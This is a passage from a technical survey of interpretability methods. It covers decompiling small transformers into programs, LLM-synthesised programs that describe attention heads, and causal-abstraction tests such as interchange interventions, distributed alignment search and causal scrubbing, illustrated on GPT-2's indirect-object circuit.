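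Line 1 computes each token's share of the sequence so far. After "BOS a a b", the shares are 2/4 for "a", 1/4 for "b" and 1/4 for BOS. Since BOS occurs exactly once, dividing the difference between the "a" and "b" shares by the BOS share gives the depth, which is 1 here. Line 2 then allows another "a" if the depth is below 4, a "b" if it is above 0, and the end of the string if it is exactly 0. Changing the 4 to a 3 would give a program for depth 3, so a short program for the task exists, but we can't tell from the failed extraction whether the depth-3 network uses something like it.

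Some evidence does point to more complicated mechanisms. When Huang and colleagues kept the original layer normalization, most of the networks that had failed still needed many connections to reach a 90% match. They also cite theoretical work showing that C-RASP, a closely related dialect, cannot express the rule for one of the five languages.

The choice of test inputs also creates a problem when a network doesn't generalize. One counting network was right on 100% of inputs up to length 50, 24% of those from 51 to 100, and none of the longer ones. If the three ranges are equally common, a program that always counts correctly would match this network on only about 41% of inputs, so a program would have to reproduce the network's mistakes to pass the test. The link between generalization and successful extraction is therefore partly a consequence of the test.

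Huang and colleagues checked this on six networks that did well on the training lengths but poorly on longer inputs. They matched programs to the networks only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, which made three of the six decompilable. For the other three, making layer normalization linear still brought match accuracy close to zero, which is better evidence that they have no short D-RASP program. The programs from the first three can't explain why those networks fail on longer inputs, because they don't match the networks on those inputs.

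The 90% threshold, which Huang and colleagues say they chose by common sense, also affects the count. The depth-12 bracket network was slightly below 90% after the first pruning stage and passed only after later stages, so a strict rule at the first stage would have given 8 of 14 languages. The threshold is harder to meet when answers are long. A program that agrees with the network on 99.8% of tokens would match only about 86% of 75-token answers, if the disagreements are independent. On a task with a one-token answer, a program could disagree with the network on every close vote and still pass if close votes made up less than a tenth of the inputs.

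A network counts as decompiled even if none of its tables or functions matches a primitive, so an incomplete library of primitives can't explain the failures, though it can make a success look more complete than it is. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations. Replacement also lowered match accuracy from 92% to 80% for one interleaved-majority program and from 94% to 86% for one counting program, which put both final versions below the threshold.

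When an operation has not been replaced by a primitive, one line can contain most of the computation. The program for strings with an even number of "a"s has five lines, but a single `element_wise_op` computes whether the number is even, and its function is still a small neural network. Similarly, people found the depth rule for brackets by examining sample inputs and outputs of line 2. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of simplicity unless the operations in them are also simple, as they are in the three-line program for the most frequent letter.

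A failed extraction is good evidence that no short D-RASP program reproduces the network's behaviour on the chosen inputs once layer normalization is made linear. A short program in another language may still reproduce that behaviour, or the network may combine many partial rules.

### Why a program can cover every length

A circuit usually shows which connections matter on one kind of prompt. In the copying task, the number to output next could be anywhere in the string, so a circuit drawn position by position would need connections from every position. Line 3 of the copying program covers every case with a single rule, because it refers to tokens and their neighbours instead of fixed positions. *Decompiling Transformers*, LaCoCo Lab's web page for the project, accordingly describes the programs as "universal algorithms".

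Programs also leave out where in the network each step happens, which makes it easier to compare networks. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different pruned graphs but only one program. A program can also reveal differences that accuracy doesn't. Huang and colleagues decompiled one network at two stages of its training to copy strings without repeated pairs. At the earlier stage, the network matched the last two tokens separately and added the scores. Later it used an MLP layer to combine three tokens into a single variable. Accuracy was about the same at both stages.

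The copying program can run on a string of any length, but the network can't because it has no position embeddings beyond its maximum input size. Huang and colleagues tested agreement only up to 150 tokens. The depth-2 bracket program gives unequal weights to opening and closing brackets, which works at these lengths but may cause errors on much longer strings.

### Whether language models contain such programs

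Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because the training data requires so much grammar and factual knowledge. A model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. The best evidence for this is induction heads, which do what the copying program does and appear in many language models. But Huang and colleagues have not tried their method on one.

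Several parts of the method would have to change first. The translation assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most newer models don't use. Other researchers have fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without ordinary layer normalization with little loss in performance, but a program extracted after fine-tuning would describe the altered model, not the original.

The tables would also be much larger. The copying network has a vocabulary of about 150 tokens, so a token-by-token table has roughly 22,500 entries. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each such table would have about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read without a primitive that summarizes them. A more limited approach is to write programs for single attention heads and leave the rest of the language model unchanged.

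## Replacing attention heads in language models with programs

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model to write programs for individual attention heads, one per head, in four other models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT, which reads text in both directions. Each program takes a sentence and returns an attention matrix, in which row *i* lists the weight token *i* gives to every token. The language model writing the program is given only examples of the head's attention, whereas the decompilers start from a network's weights.

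### How a language model writes the programs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and keep the largest 2.5% of each head's attention weights.
2. List the token pairs and their weights in a prompt and ask Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, for a Python function that reproduces them. The function can use standard software for analysing grammar.
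3. Run the function, show Claude the sentences where it fits best and worst, and ask for one revision.
4. Keep whichever version fits better on held-out sentences.

This produced 1,664 programs for about $150, or nine cents per head. Many of the programs that fit best are simple. A program for a head that always looks at the first token needs only a few lines:

```
def first_token(sentence):
    n = len(tokenize(sentence))
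    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1
    return A
```

Other programs use grammar. An example in *ViewLLM*, an earlier project page by Hayes, Andreas and Li, makes each word attend to the words it is grammatically linked to.

The result depends on the example sentences. One published prompt concerns GPT-2's head 0.1, a duplicate-token head in the Mary-and-John circuit. No word occurs twice in the prompt's first sentence, and nearly every token attends almost entirely to itself. A program that always returned this pattern would fit that sentence very well but miss the head's role in the circuit, where the second "John" has to attend to the first.

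### Measuring the overlap

Hayes and colleagues score a program by intersection over union (IoU). If *A* is the head's attention matrix and *Â* is the program's, then

$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Take the two-token text "Mary laughed". In a GPT-style model, "Mary" can attend only to itself. Suppose "laughed" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.2 to itself, while the program above gives all of it to "Mary":

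$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{1 + 0 + 0.8 + 0}{1 + 0 + 1 + 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

Because every row adds up to 1, the score depends only on *m*, the average share of attention that the program puts in the wrong place:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1 - m}{1 + m}$$

Here *m* is 0.1, since the program misplaces none of the attention in the first row and 0.2 of it in the second. A score of 0.69 corresponds to 18% misplaced attention, and 0.79 to 12%.

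The score counts all attention equally, whether or not it affects the output. If a head attends to the first token from 95% of positions but has its useful effect on the output only from the other 5%, the `first_token` program would misplace at most 5% of the attention and score at least 0.90, even though it describes none of the attention behind that effect. This may be a problem in practice, because Hayes and colleagues report that many heads in Llama-3B attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else.

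### How well the programs fit

Another head's program may fit a head better than its own, so Hayes and colleagues also searched all the programs written for a model and chose the best one for each head. Their main text and appendix give different averages for this search.

| Model | Heads | Own program | Best program (appendix) | Best program (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
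| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | – | – | 0.79 |

BERT had the worst fit of the four models, and in every model a substantial share of heads scored below 0.60.

For 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%), a program written for another head fitted better than the head's own. In TinyLlama this was true of all but one head. The average margins were large, at 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in TinyLlama, so these were not just narrow losses to near-copies, which could easily happen when a program competes with hundreds of others. The program that ended up describing a head therefore usually came from Claude's reading of a different head's examples. Much of the method's success came from searching the library, which worked partly because many heads have similar patterns.

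This also affects how to interpret the improvement with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models have narrower functions, which makes them easier to describe. Yet the programs written for TinyLlama's heads fit worse than those written for GPT-2's heads. TinyLlama's programs fit better only after the search, which had almost five times as many programs to choose from.

### Replacing a head or deleting it

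Hayes and colleagues replace each head's attention matrix with the one its attention program produces, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap, and let the rest of the model run normally. They call this an interchange intervention, although it doesn't use a value from another input.

They measured the effect on perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices. On the same kind of children's stories that the programs came from, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%, for example from 10 to 11.6. On six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, they could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy. They conclude from this that the programs "almost completely capture the functional role" of those heads.

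Two of the paper's comparisons support the programs. In the first, replacing only 5% of TinyLlama's heads with a crude positional pattern raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. In the second, heads received random programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that looks at the first token. With a quarter of Llama-3B's heads replaced this way, accuracy was 26% on mostly four-option science questions, about what guessing would give. The categories overlap, so some of the "wrong" programs may have been partly right, but that would make the damage smaller.

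A wrong program makes a head copy irrelevant information into the residual stream, which can do more harm than copying nothing, so deleting the head is a fairer comparison. If deleting the heads that are easiest to fit lowered accuracy as little as replacing them did, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions couldn't show whether a program captures what a head does or does nothing useful. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of their high-scoring programs are not very complex. In some models, replacing a few heads improved accuracy, which they say may resemble the effect of pruning, or removing heads that a model doesn't need. The test is also imprecise, because with 200 questions per set, chance alone can easily move accuracy by three or four points.

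Deleting a head and replacing it with a program are most likely to have similar effects when the head attends mainly to the first token. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with no information to move must still attend to some token, often the first. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) explains that this can be harmless because the value at that token is often close to zero, which makes the head's output close to zero too. Replacing such a head with `first_token` then has almost the same effect as deleting it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating heads with high first-token attention consistently has little effect.

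This isn't true of every model. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that process several kinds of media. Removing some of their first-token heads clearly improved performance, while removing others with similar attention scores made it worse. `first_token` would describe both groups equally well, so it can't explain why removing them had different effects.

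Cheap deletion doesn't prove that a head is idle either. Other heads may compensate, as they do when researchers ablate the name movers in GPT-2. The more useful test is on heads whose deletion does serious damage, where a researcher can ask how much of that damage the program prevents. McDougall and colleagues used a score of this kind for head 10.7, the head that suppresses predicted repeats:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{simplified}}}{D_{\text{deleted}}}$$

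*D* measures how far the model's output probabilities move from those of the intact model. "Deleted" means that the head's direct effect on the output is mean-ablated. A simplified head that is no better than a deleted one scores 0. For example, a simplified head that causes a change of 0.02 scores 0 if deletion also causes a change of 0.02, but 90% if deletion causes a change of 0.2.

A program should also beat a fixed attention pattern that doesn't depend on the words. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced heads' attention with its average over many texts. In BERT and two related families of models, they could usually do this to half of the heads without a major loss in performance. On recognizing names of people and places, one of the models, RoBERTa-base, scored 0.92 with normal attention, 0.89 with every head averaged and 0.57 with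 every head deleted. The fixed patterns therefore preserved most of attention's contribution to this task. Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, which may have hidden some of the damage, so their figures don't carry over directly to GPT-2 or Llama. But if averaged attention worked as well as a head's program in those models, the program's rules about particular words would have added nothing to performance.

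### Where a head looks and what it writes

Even a program with an overlap of 1 describes only part of a head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, separate the choice of which tokens to read from what the head does with them. Its output at position *i* is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $W_V$ selects what to read there and $W_O$ determines what to write. The program supplies only $A_{ij}$. In the replacement experiments, the trained $W_V$ and $W_O$ still do the rest, and the program's text doesn't mention them.

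A program that approximates a head's attention pattern can leave out the head's effect on the output. In the Mary-and-John circuit, name movers and negative name movers both attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence, so one short program could approximate both patterns on these sentences. But the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", while the negative name movers lower it.

A head's output may also be harder to simplify than its attention pattern. McDougall and colleagues kept 95.2% of head 10.7's effect when they simplified only its attention, but 81.1% when they simplified only its output. This is a single head, but the larger loss came from simplifying the output, which an attention program leaves unchanged.

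Their rule for the head's attention also depends on the earlier layers' predictions, which aren't in the text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that word, and the later head was comparing the two countries. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A program that reads only the text could reproduce this in principle, but it would also have to reproduce the earlier head's computation.

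Some heads also do several things. Another head in the same model attends from a line break to the previous one, between the pieces of a long word, and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776. Luger and colleagues tried the years from 1000 to 1999 one by one and found that the head attended strongly only up to 1986, though examples had suggested that the last pattern covers the whole range. Children's stories rarely mention years, so a program based on these stories could leave out this behavior and still have a high overlap.

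### From a library of programs to an account of a behaviour

A library of head programs doesn't show how the heads work together, and better fits alone wouldn't change this. If a program reproduced the name movers' attention perfectly by finding the name that occurs only once in the text, GPT-2 would still answer "Mary". But the program would remove one of the main connections in the circuit, because the name movers would no longer respond to the S-inhibition heads. Disabling those heads would then no longer affect where the name movers attend.

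To describe the whole behaviour, the programs have to pass values to each other. In simplified form, the account could look like this:

```
repeat  = find_earlier_copy(tokens)       # duplicate-token heads
avoid   = send_to_end(repeat)             # S-inhibition heads
look_at = choose_name(tokens, avoid)      # name movers
logits += copy_name(tokens, look_at)      # name movers' output
```

Only the first line of the code depends on the text alone. If a researcher changes `repeat`, the later values change with it, and the same change in GPT-2 should have the corresponding effect. The last line includes what the name movers write, which an attention program would omit. The code still leaves out several groups of heads and the MLP layers, without which the model prefers "John".

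Researchers have made progress on the missing parts separately. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for GPT-2 small that connect where a head attends with what it outputs. Under a typical rule, a particular output feature becomes active if "If" occurs earlier and the current token is "then". Other rules describe what suppresses a feature. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses unless the word "twitter" draws attention away. About 100 rules of the first type describe most features well, although the fit gets worse in later layers. The remaining work they list is to combine heads within a layer, add the MLP layers and connect rules across layers.

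In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) connect heads across layers for one prompt at a time. They extend attribution graphs to show which features make a head attend to a token and how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The relevant heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the input that determines where these heads attend, the model gave generic aunt names instead.

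They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. Fewer than half as many were enough when they held the other heads' attention fixed, probably because those heads otherwise compensate. A test of a program library would therefore have to replace all the heads involved in a behaviour together, including those that compensate when others fail. Hayes and colleagues replaced many heads at once, but chose them by how well the programs fitted, which is little evidence of whether the heads take part in the same behaviour.

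## Stating a causal model and testing it by interchange

Causal abstraction defines when a small causal model is a faithful simplification of a larger system. It is the theory behind testing whether changing one variable, such as `repeat` in the Mary-and-John program, has the same effect in the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that researchers have also applied it to weather patterns and human brains. Neural networks are easier to study this way because a researcher can read and change every activation exactly.

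### From a hypothesis to a score

The test takes six steps:

1. Choose the variables and write the rules that connect them. The resulting high-level causal model has to give an output for every input in the test.
2. Say where each variable should sit in the network, for example in the residual stream at one layer and one token. This is its site, and the alignment map records which site belongs to which variable.
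3. Pick pairs of inputs. One input in each pair is the base and the other is the source.
4. Run both systems on the source, and save the variable's value and the activation at its site. Then run both on the base, but with the saved value and activation in place of the usual ones.
5. Compare the two outputs.
6. Repeat for many pairs and report how often the outputs agree.

Step 4 is the interchange intervention. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the causal model, $X$ for its variable, $\mathcal{N}$ for the network and $L$ for the site. With base *b* and source *s*, the two outputs are

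$$\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b)$$

where $X(s)$ and $L(s)$ are the value and the activation from the source run. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs in the test set *P* on which they match:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \left[\, \mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) \,\right]$$

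The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The test does not require decoding the activation, because it treats the activation as holding whatever value the causal model computes for the same source.

If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. The test is harder when they differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is right on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The causal model has two variables, which allows 32 swaps, and the network's output differs from the model's on six of them. Its IIA is 81.25%, even though its accuracy is 100%.

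### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three digits *a*, *b* and *c*. It could compute *a* + *b* first and then add *c*, or compute *b* + *c* first and then add *a*. Both hypotheses predict the right total for all 1,000 possible inputs, so checking the network's outputs can't distinguish them.

Swapping a site's value in the base run for its value in the source run can show whether the site holds *a* + *b* or *b* + *c*. Suppose the base input (*a*, *b*, *c*) is (1, 2, 3), which totals 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 7). If the site holds *a* + *b*, the source run supplies 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the 3 from the base and outputs 12. If the site holds *b* + *c*, the source run supplies 5 + 7 = 12, and the network adds the 1 from the base and outputs 13.

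The example is adapted from Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, who illustrated the swap with the source (4, 5, 6). That source would not have separated the two hypotheses:

| What the site holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 13 | 15 |
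| The total | 15 | 16 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each number in the source (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than the matching number in the base, so replacing any two adds 6. The source (4, 5, 7) still gives the same result for *b* + *c* and *a* + *c*, but (4, 6, 9) gives a different result for each of the five cases. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test. A researcher who used only sources like (4, 5, 6) could report an IIA of 100% for a false hypothesis.

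Random pairs can also be uninformative. Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models carry the one when they add two-digit numbers. In their example, the base is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. But in roughly half of all random pairs, both sums need a carry or neither does. The causal model then predicts no change, so a site with no effect on the output would pass the test.

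The last row of the number table shows the advantage of swapping over a probe, a classifier trained to read a variable from an activation. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, whereas swapping that information would leave the answer at 6. However, swapping cannot distinguish a site that stores *a* and *b* separately, for a later layer to add, from one that stores their sum, because both would give the same outputs.

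### Letting a variable occupy a direction

Early tests assigned each variable to its own neurons, but networks often spread a variable over neurons that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-neuron example in which a correct hypothesis fails for this reason. The network computes whether two inputs are both 1, and an output above 0 means "true". The causal model has one variable for each input.

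The network's weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20°, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the base's first variable with the source's should change the answer to "true".

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with neuron 1 swapped | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
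| Base with the rotated variable swapped | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

For the last row, the researcher rotates both pairs of activations back by 20°, which recovers the original inputs as coordinates. Swapping the first coordinate and undoing the rotation gives the predicted answer. The network does contain the variable, in a direction that involves both neurons.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations from the base and source runs, the swap produces

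$$h' = R^\top \left[ (1 - m) \odot R h_b + m \odot R h_s \right]$$

Here *R* is a rotation matrix, and *m* has a 1 for each rotated coordinate that belongs to the variable and a 0 for the others. The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. Gradient descent adjusts *R* to bring the network's outputs after swaps closer to those of the causal model. The network and the causal model stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that receives four objects and reports whether the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. Their main causal model computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. The learned rotation reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while the best assignment to groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 0.60. A rival model that stores only the identity of the first object scored close to chance, at most 0.55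 in any layer. These scores come from the data used to learn the rotation, so they show that a matching direction exists for that data but not how well it works on new data.

DAS can also check for the blind spot in the three-number example. After finding a direction for a relation, the researchers learned a second rotation within it to look for the separate objects. For equality, this scored about 0.50, which is chance, so the network seems to store the relation itself. In BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", had an IIA of 1.00. But the second rotation recovered the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 0.98, so BERT was largely storing the two words rather than the relation between them.

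The researcher still has to choose how many coordinates to assign to a variable. With 1,024 dimensions, a complete search would require training DAS 1,024 times. Boundless DAS, a scaled-up version, learns this number along with the rotation by letting the entries of *m* take values between 0 and 1 during training and then setting each to 0 or 1. Both versions use only rotations, which are linear, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from non-linear methods.

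### Four hypotheses about Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS and applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. Alpaca was prompted to answer yes if an amount of money fell between two prices and no otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four causal models, each of which solves the task perfectly.

| Causal model | Variables to swap | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
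|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper price? | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two prices as a single value | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The models predict different answers for some pairs of prompts. Suppose the base prompt asks whether $1.50 is between $2.00 and $6.00, and the source prompt asks whether $9.00 is between $3.00 and $8.00. The correct answer to both is no. The left-boundary model has a variable for whether the amount is above the lower price, which is true for the source. Setting it to true in the base changes that model's answer to yes, because $1.50 is also below $6.00. Swapping the midpoint or the whole range leaves the answer at no. If Alpaca outputs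 yes after the swap, its answer is wrong for both prompts, and only the boundary models predict it.

The boundary models' advantage is larger when scores are measured against the random baseline. They score 0.36 to 0.40 above it, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two models. The small difference between the boundary models is weaker evidence. The left-boundary model doesn't specify how Alpaca checks the upper price, so it has one fewer variable to locate, and Wu and colleagues found that aligning two variables at once lowers scores slightly.

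A search over rotations can find patterns by chance, so the transfer tests are important. Wu and colleagues learned the left-boundary alignment on prompts with a range of $5.49 to $8.49. It scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a range of $2.51 to $5.51. The two-boundary alignment scored 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the prompt and when they changed the answers from yes and no to true and false. They also ran the search on an untrained network of the same size, where IIA reached up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0 in every transfer test.

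The result covers only ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on others. The low scores also don't rule out every way of using a midpoint, since Alpaca could represent one non-linearly or at a site outside the search.

A causal model that always gives the correct answer will disagree with the network whenever the network makes a mistake. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend in *Bucketing the Good Apples* testing only on inputs that the network gets right, and Mueller and colleagues do the same. This keeps the network's mistakes from counting against the causal model, but the score then provides no evidence about why the network makes them.

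Plausible hypotheses sometimes fail. When Mueller and colleagues used DAS to look for a carry variable, its IIA at the best layer was only 0.65 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.35 in Gemma-2 2B. These models may not add by carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

### Resampling everything that should not matter

Causal scrubbing works in the opposite direction. Instead of changing a variable and predicting a new answer, the researcher makes every change that should leave the answer alone. The method comes from an AI safety organisation and appears in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). A hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement:

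- If an activation is supposed to represent a variable, replace it with its activation on a random input where the variable has the same value.
- If an activation is supposed to be irrelevant, replace it with its activation on any random input.

Suppose again that a site holds *a* + *b* and the input is (1, 2, 3). The source (2, 1, 8) is permitted because its first two numbers also add up to 3, and the output should stay at 6. If the site instead holds *b* + *c*, it will supply 9 and the output will be 1 + 9 = 10.

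The program starts at the output and works backwards, making these replacements for each component, then for everything that feeds into it, and so on. One run can therefore combine activations from dozens of inputs. The score is the share of performance that survives,

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{\ell_{\text{shuffled}} - \ell_{\text{scrubbed}}}{\ell_{\text{shuffled}} - \ell_{\text{network}}}$$

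where $\ell$ is the loss and "shuffled" means that the right answers have been randomly reassigned to inputs.

Redwood Research tested an account of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. In outline, two heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses and check that the string starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early. Adding details of how the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88%. Adding details about the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. A more specific account permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail, so the drop doesn't mean that the vaguer accounts were better.

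The method was most useful on induction heads in a two-layer model. The standard description, that these heads continue a repeated pattern, recovered only 35% of performance. A revised description recovered 86%. It let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information from the first layer reach them, and treated three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens as a special case.

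Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later called these findings negative results about interpretability and said they helped persuade the team to abandon the field. He thinks few others adopted causal scrubbing because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he considers fair. Another researcher replied that the explanation of how a network performs modular addition had done quite well on a hand-made version of the test. The two assessments are compatible, because that explanation describes a tiny network with one task.

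### What each test can refute

The tests detect different mistakes, as the three-number network shows. Suppose we propose that a site holds *S* = *a* + *b* and that the output is *S* + *c*.

| Mistake in the account | Interchange intervention | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| The site holds *b* + *c* | Detects it with a suitable source | Detects it |
| The final rule reads *S* − *c* | Detects it | Misses it |
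| A component left out of the account matters | Can miss it | Usually detects it |
| The site holds *a* and *b* separately | Misses it | Misses it |
| Another variable always matches *S* in the data | Misses it | Misses it |

Causal scrubbing doesn't detect the wrong final rule because it uses the causal model only to decide which inputs are interchangeable. A model that computes *S* − *c* permits exactly the same replacements as one that computes *S* + *c*. Geiger and colleagues (2025) make the general point that scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model, so it doesn't establish that changing that model corresponds to a change in the network.

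Interchange interventions can fail to show that an account is incomplete, because everything outside the site keeps its activation from the base run. If an MLP layer does essential work after the site, it still does that work during the swap, so the account can score 100% even if it omits the layer. Causal scrubbing replaces that layer's activation with one from a random input, which should damage the answer.

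Causal scrubbing can give an incomplete account too high a score. Redwood Research illustrates this with the negative name movers in GPT-2, which are heads that lower the model's logit for the correct name. If an account leaves these heads out, scrubbing disrupts them, which raises the score and can hide losses elsewhere. Scrubbing also requires another input that gives a variable the same value, since otherwise there is nothing to swap in. This makes the method awkward for continuous quantities.

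A researcher can address the problem in the last row of the table by constructing inputs on which the two variables differ, and interchange interventions make such pairs of inputs easy to choose. For the mistake above, DAS can search the site for separate copies of *a* and *b*. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter standard, under which each rule must correspond to its own part of the network.

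### Rewriting the Mary-and-John accounts

The plain-language account of GPT-2's completion and the role diagram cannot be tested by interchange as written, because neither specifies what value the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers.

The author could choose the subject's position, which gives the earlier `SubjectFirst` model:

```
SubjectFirst = (Subject == Name1)
Answer       = Name2 if SubjectFirst else Name1
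```

or the name itself:

```
Avoid  = Subject
Answer = whichever of Name1 and Name2 is not Avoid
```

Both give "Mary" for the base sentence, the standard one in which Mary is named first and John gives the drink. The source sentence determines whether a swap can separate them:

| Source sentence | Swapping `SubjectFirst` | Swapping `Avoid` |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave … | John | John |
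| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave … | John | Mary |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave … | John | No answer |

The first source changes the subject's name and position together, so it is as uninformative here as (4, 5, 6) was for the sums. The second changes only the position. The third shows that the rule for `Avoid` is incomplete, because if the name to avoid is "Alice", both "Mary" and "John" remain. The author has to add a rule for this case or exclude it from the claim, along with sentences that repeat both names.

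Mueller and colleagues tested whether models answering multiple-choice questions store the position of the right option or its letter. They used source inputs that changed both the order of the options and their letters, so that each hypothesis predicted a different answer. On easy science questions, the position variable reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.88 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer, which is good evidence that both models use it.

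For GPT-2, Wang and colleagues' experiments with reversed signals suggest that the causal model needs both variables. The position signal determined which name had the higher logit, but the name signal also changed the difference between the logits, which `SubjectFirst` can't explain. The position model therefore passes if the output is defined as the preferred name, but fails if it is defined as the logit difference, in which case each variable needs a weight. *PLOT* (2026) lets the criterion for matching outputs depend on the task. For this task, Mueller and colleagues chose the stricter criterion, scoring causal models by the squared error in their logits.

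The author must also choose a site. The combined output of the four S-inhibition heads at the end of the sentence is an obvious candidate, but it carries both signals. The second source sentence avoids this problem because "John" is the subject in both runs, so only the position signal should change. The author could also use DAS to look for a separate direction for each signal.

Finally, the author must decide what to leave out. Geiger and colleagues (2025) prove that any alignment between a network and a causal model combines three operations: dropping components, merging several components into one variable, and treating many activation values as one. Here the four S-inhibition heads merge into `SubjectFirst`, and all their activations on sentences where the subject comes first count as "yes". The duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads are left out, because the rule for `SubjectFirst`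 compares two names without describing how the network compares them. Explaining that step requires another variable between the names and `SubjectFirst`, with a site at the second "John" and tested with its own set of swaps.

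## Judging what a high interchange score shows

### A perfect score from an untrained network

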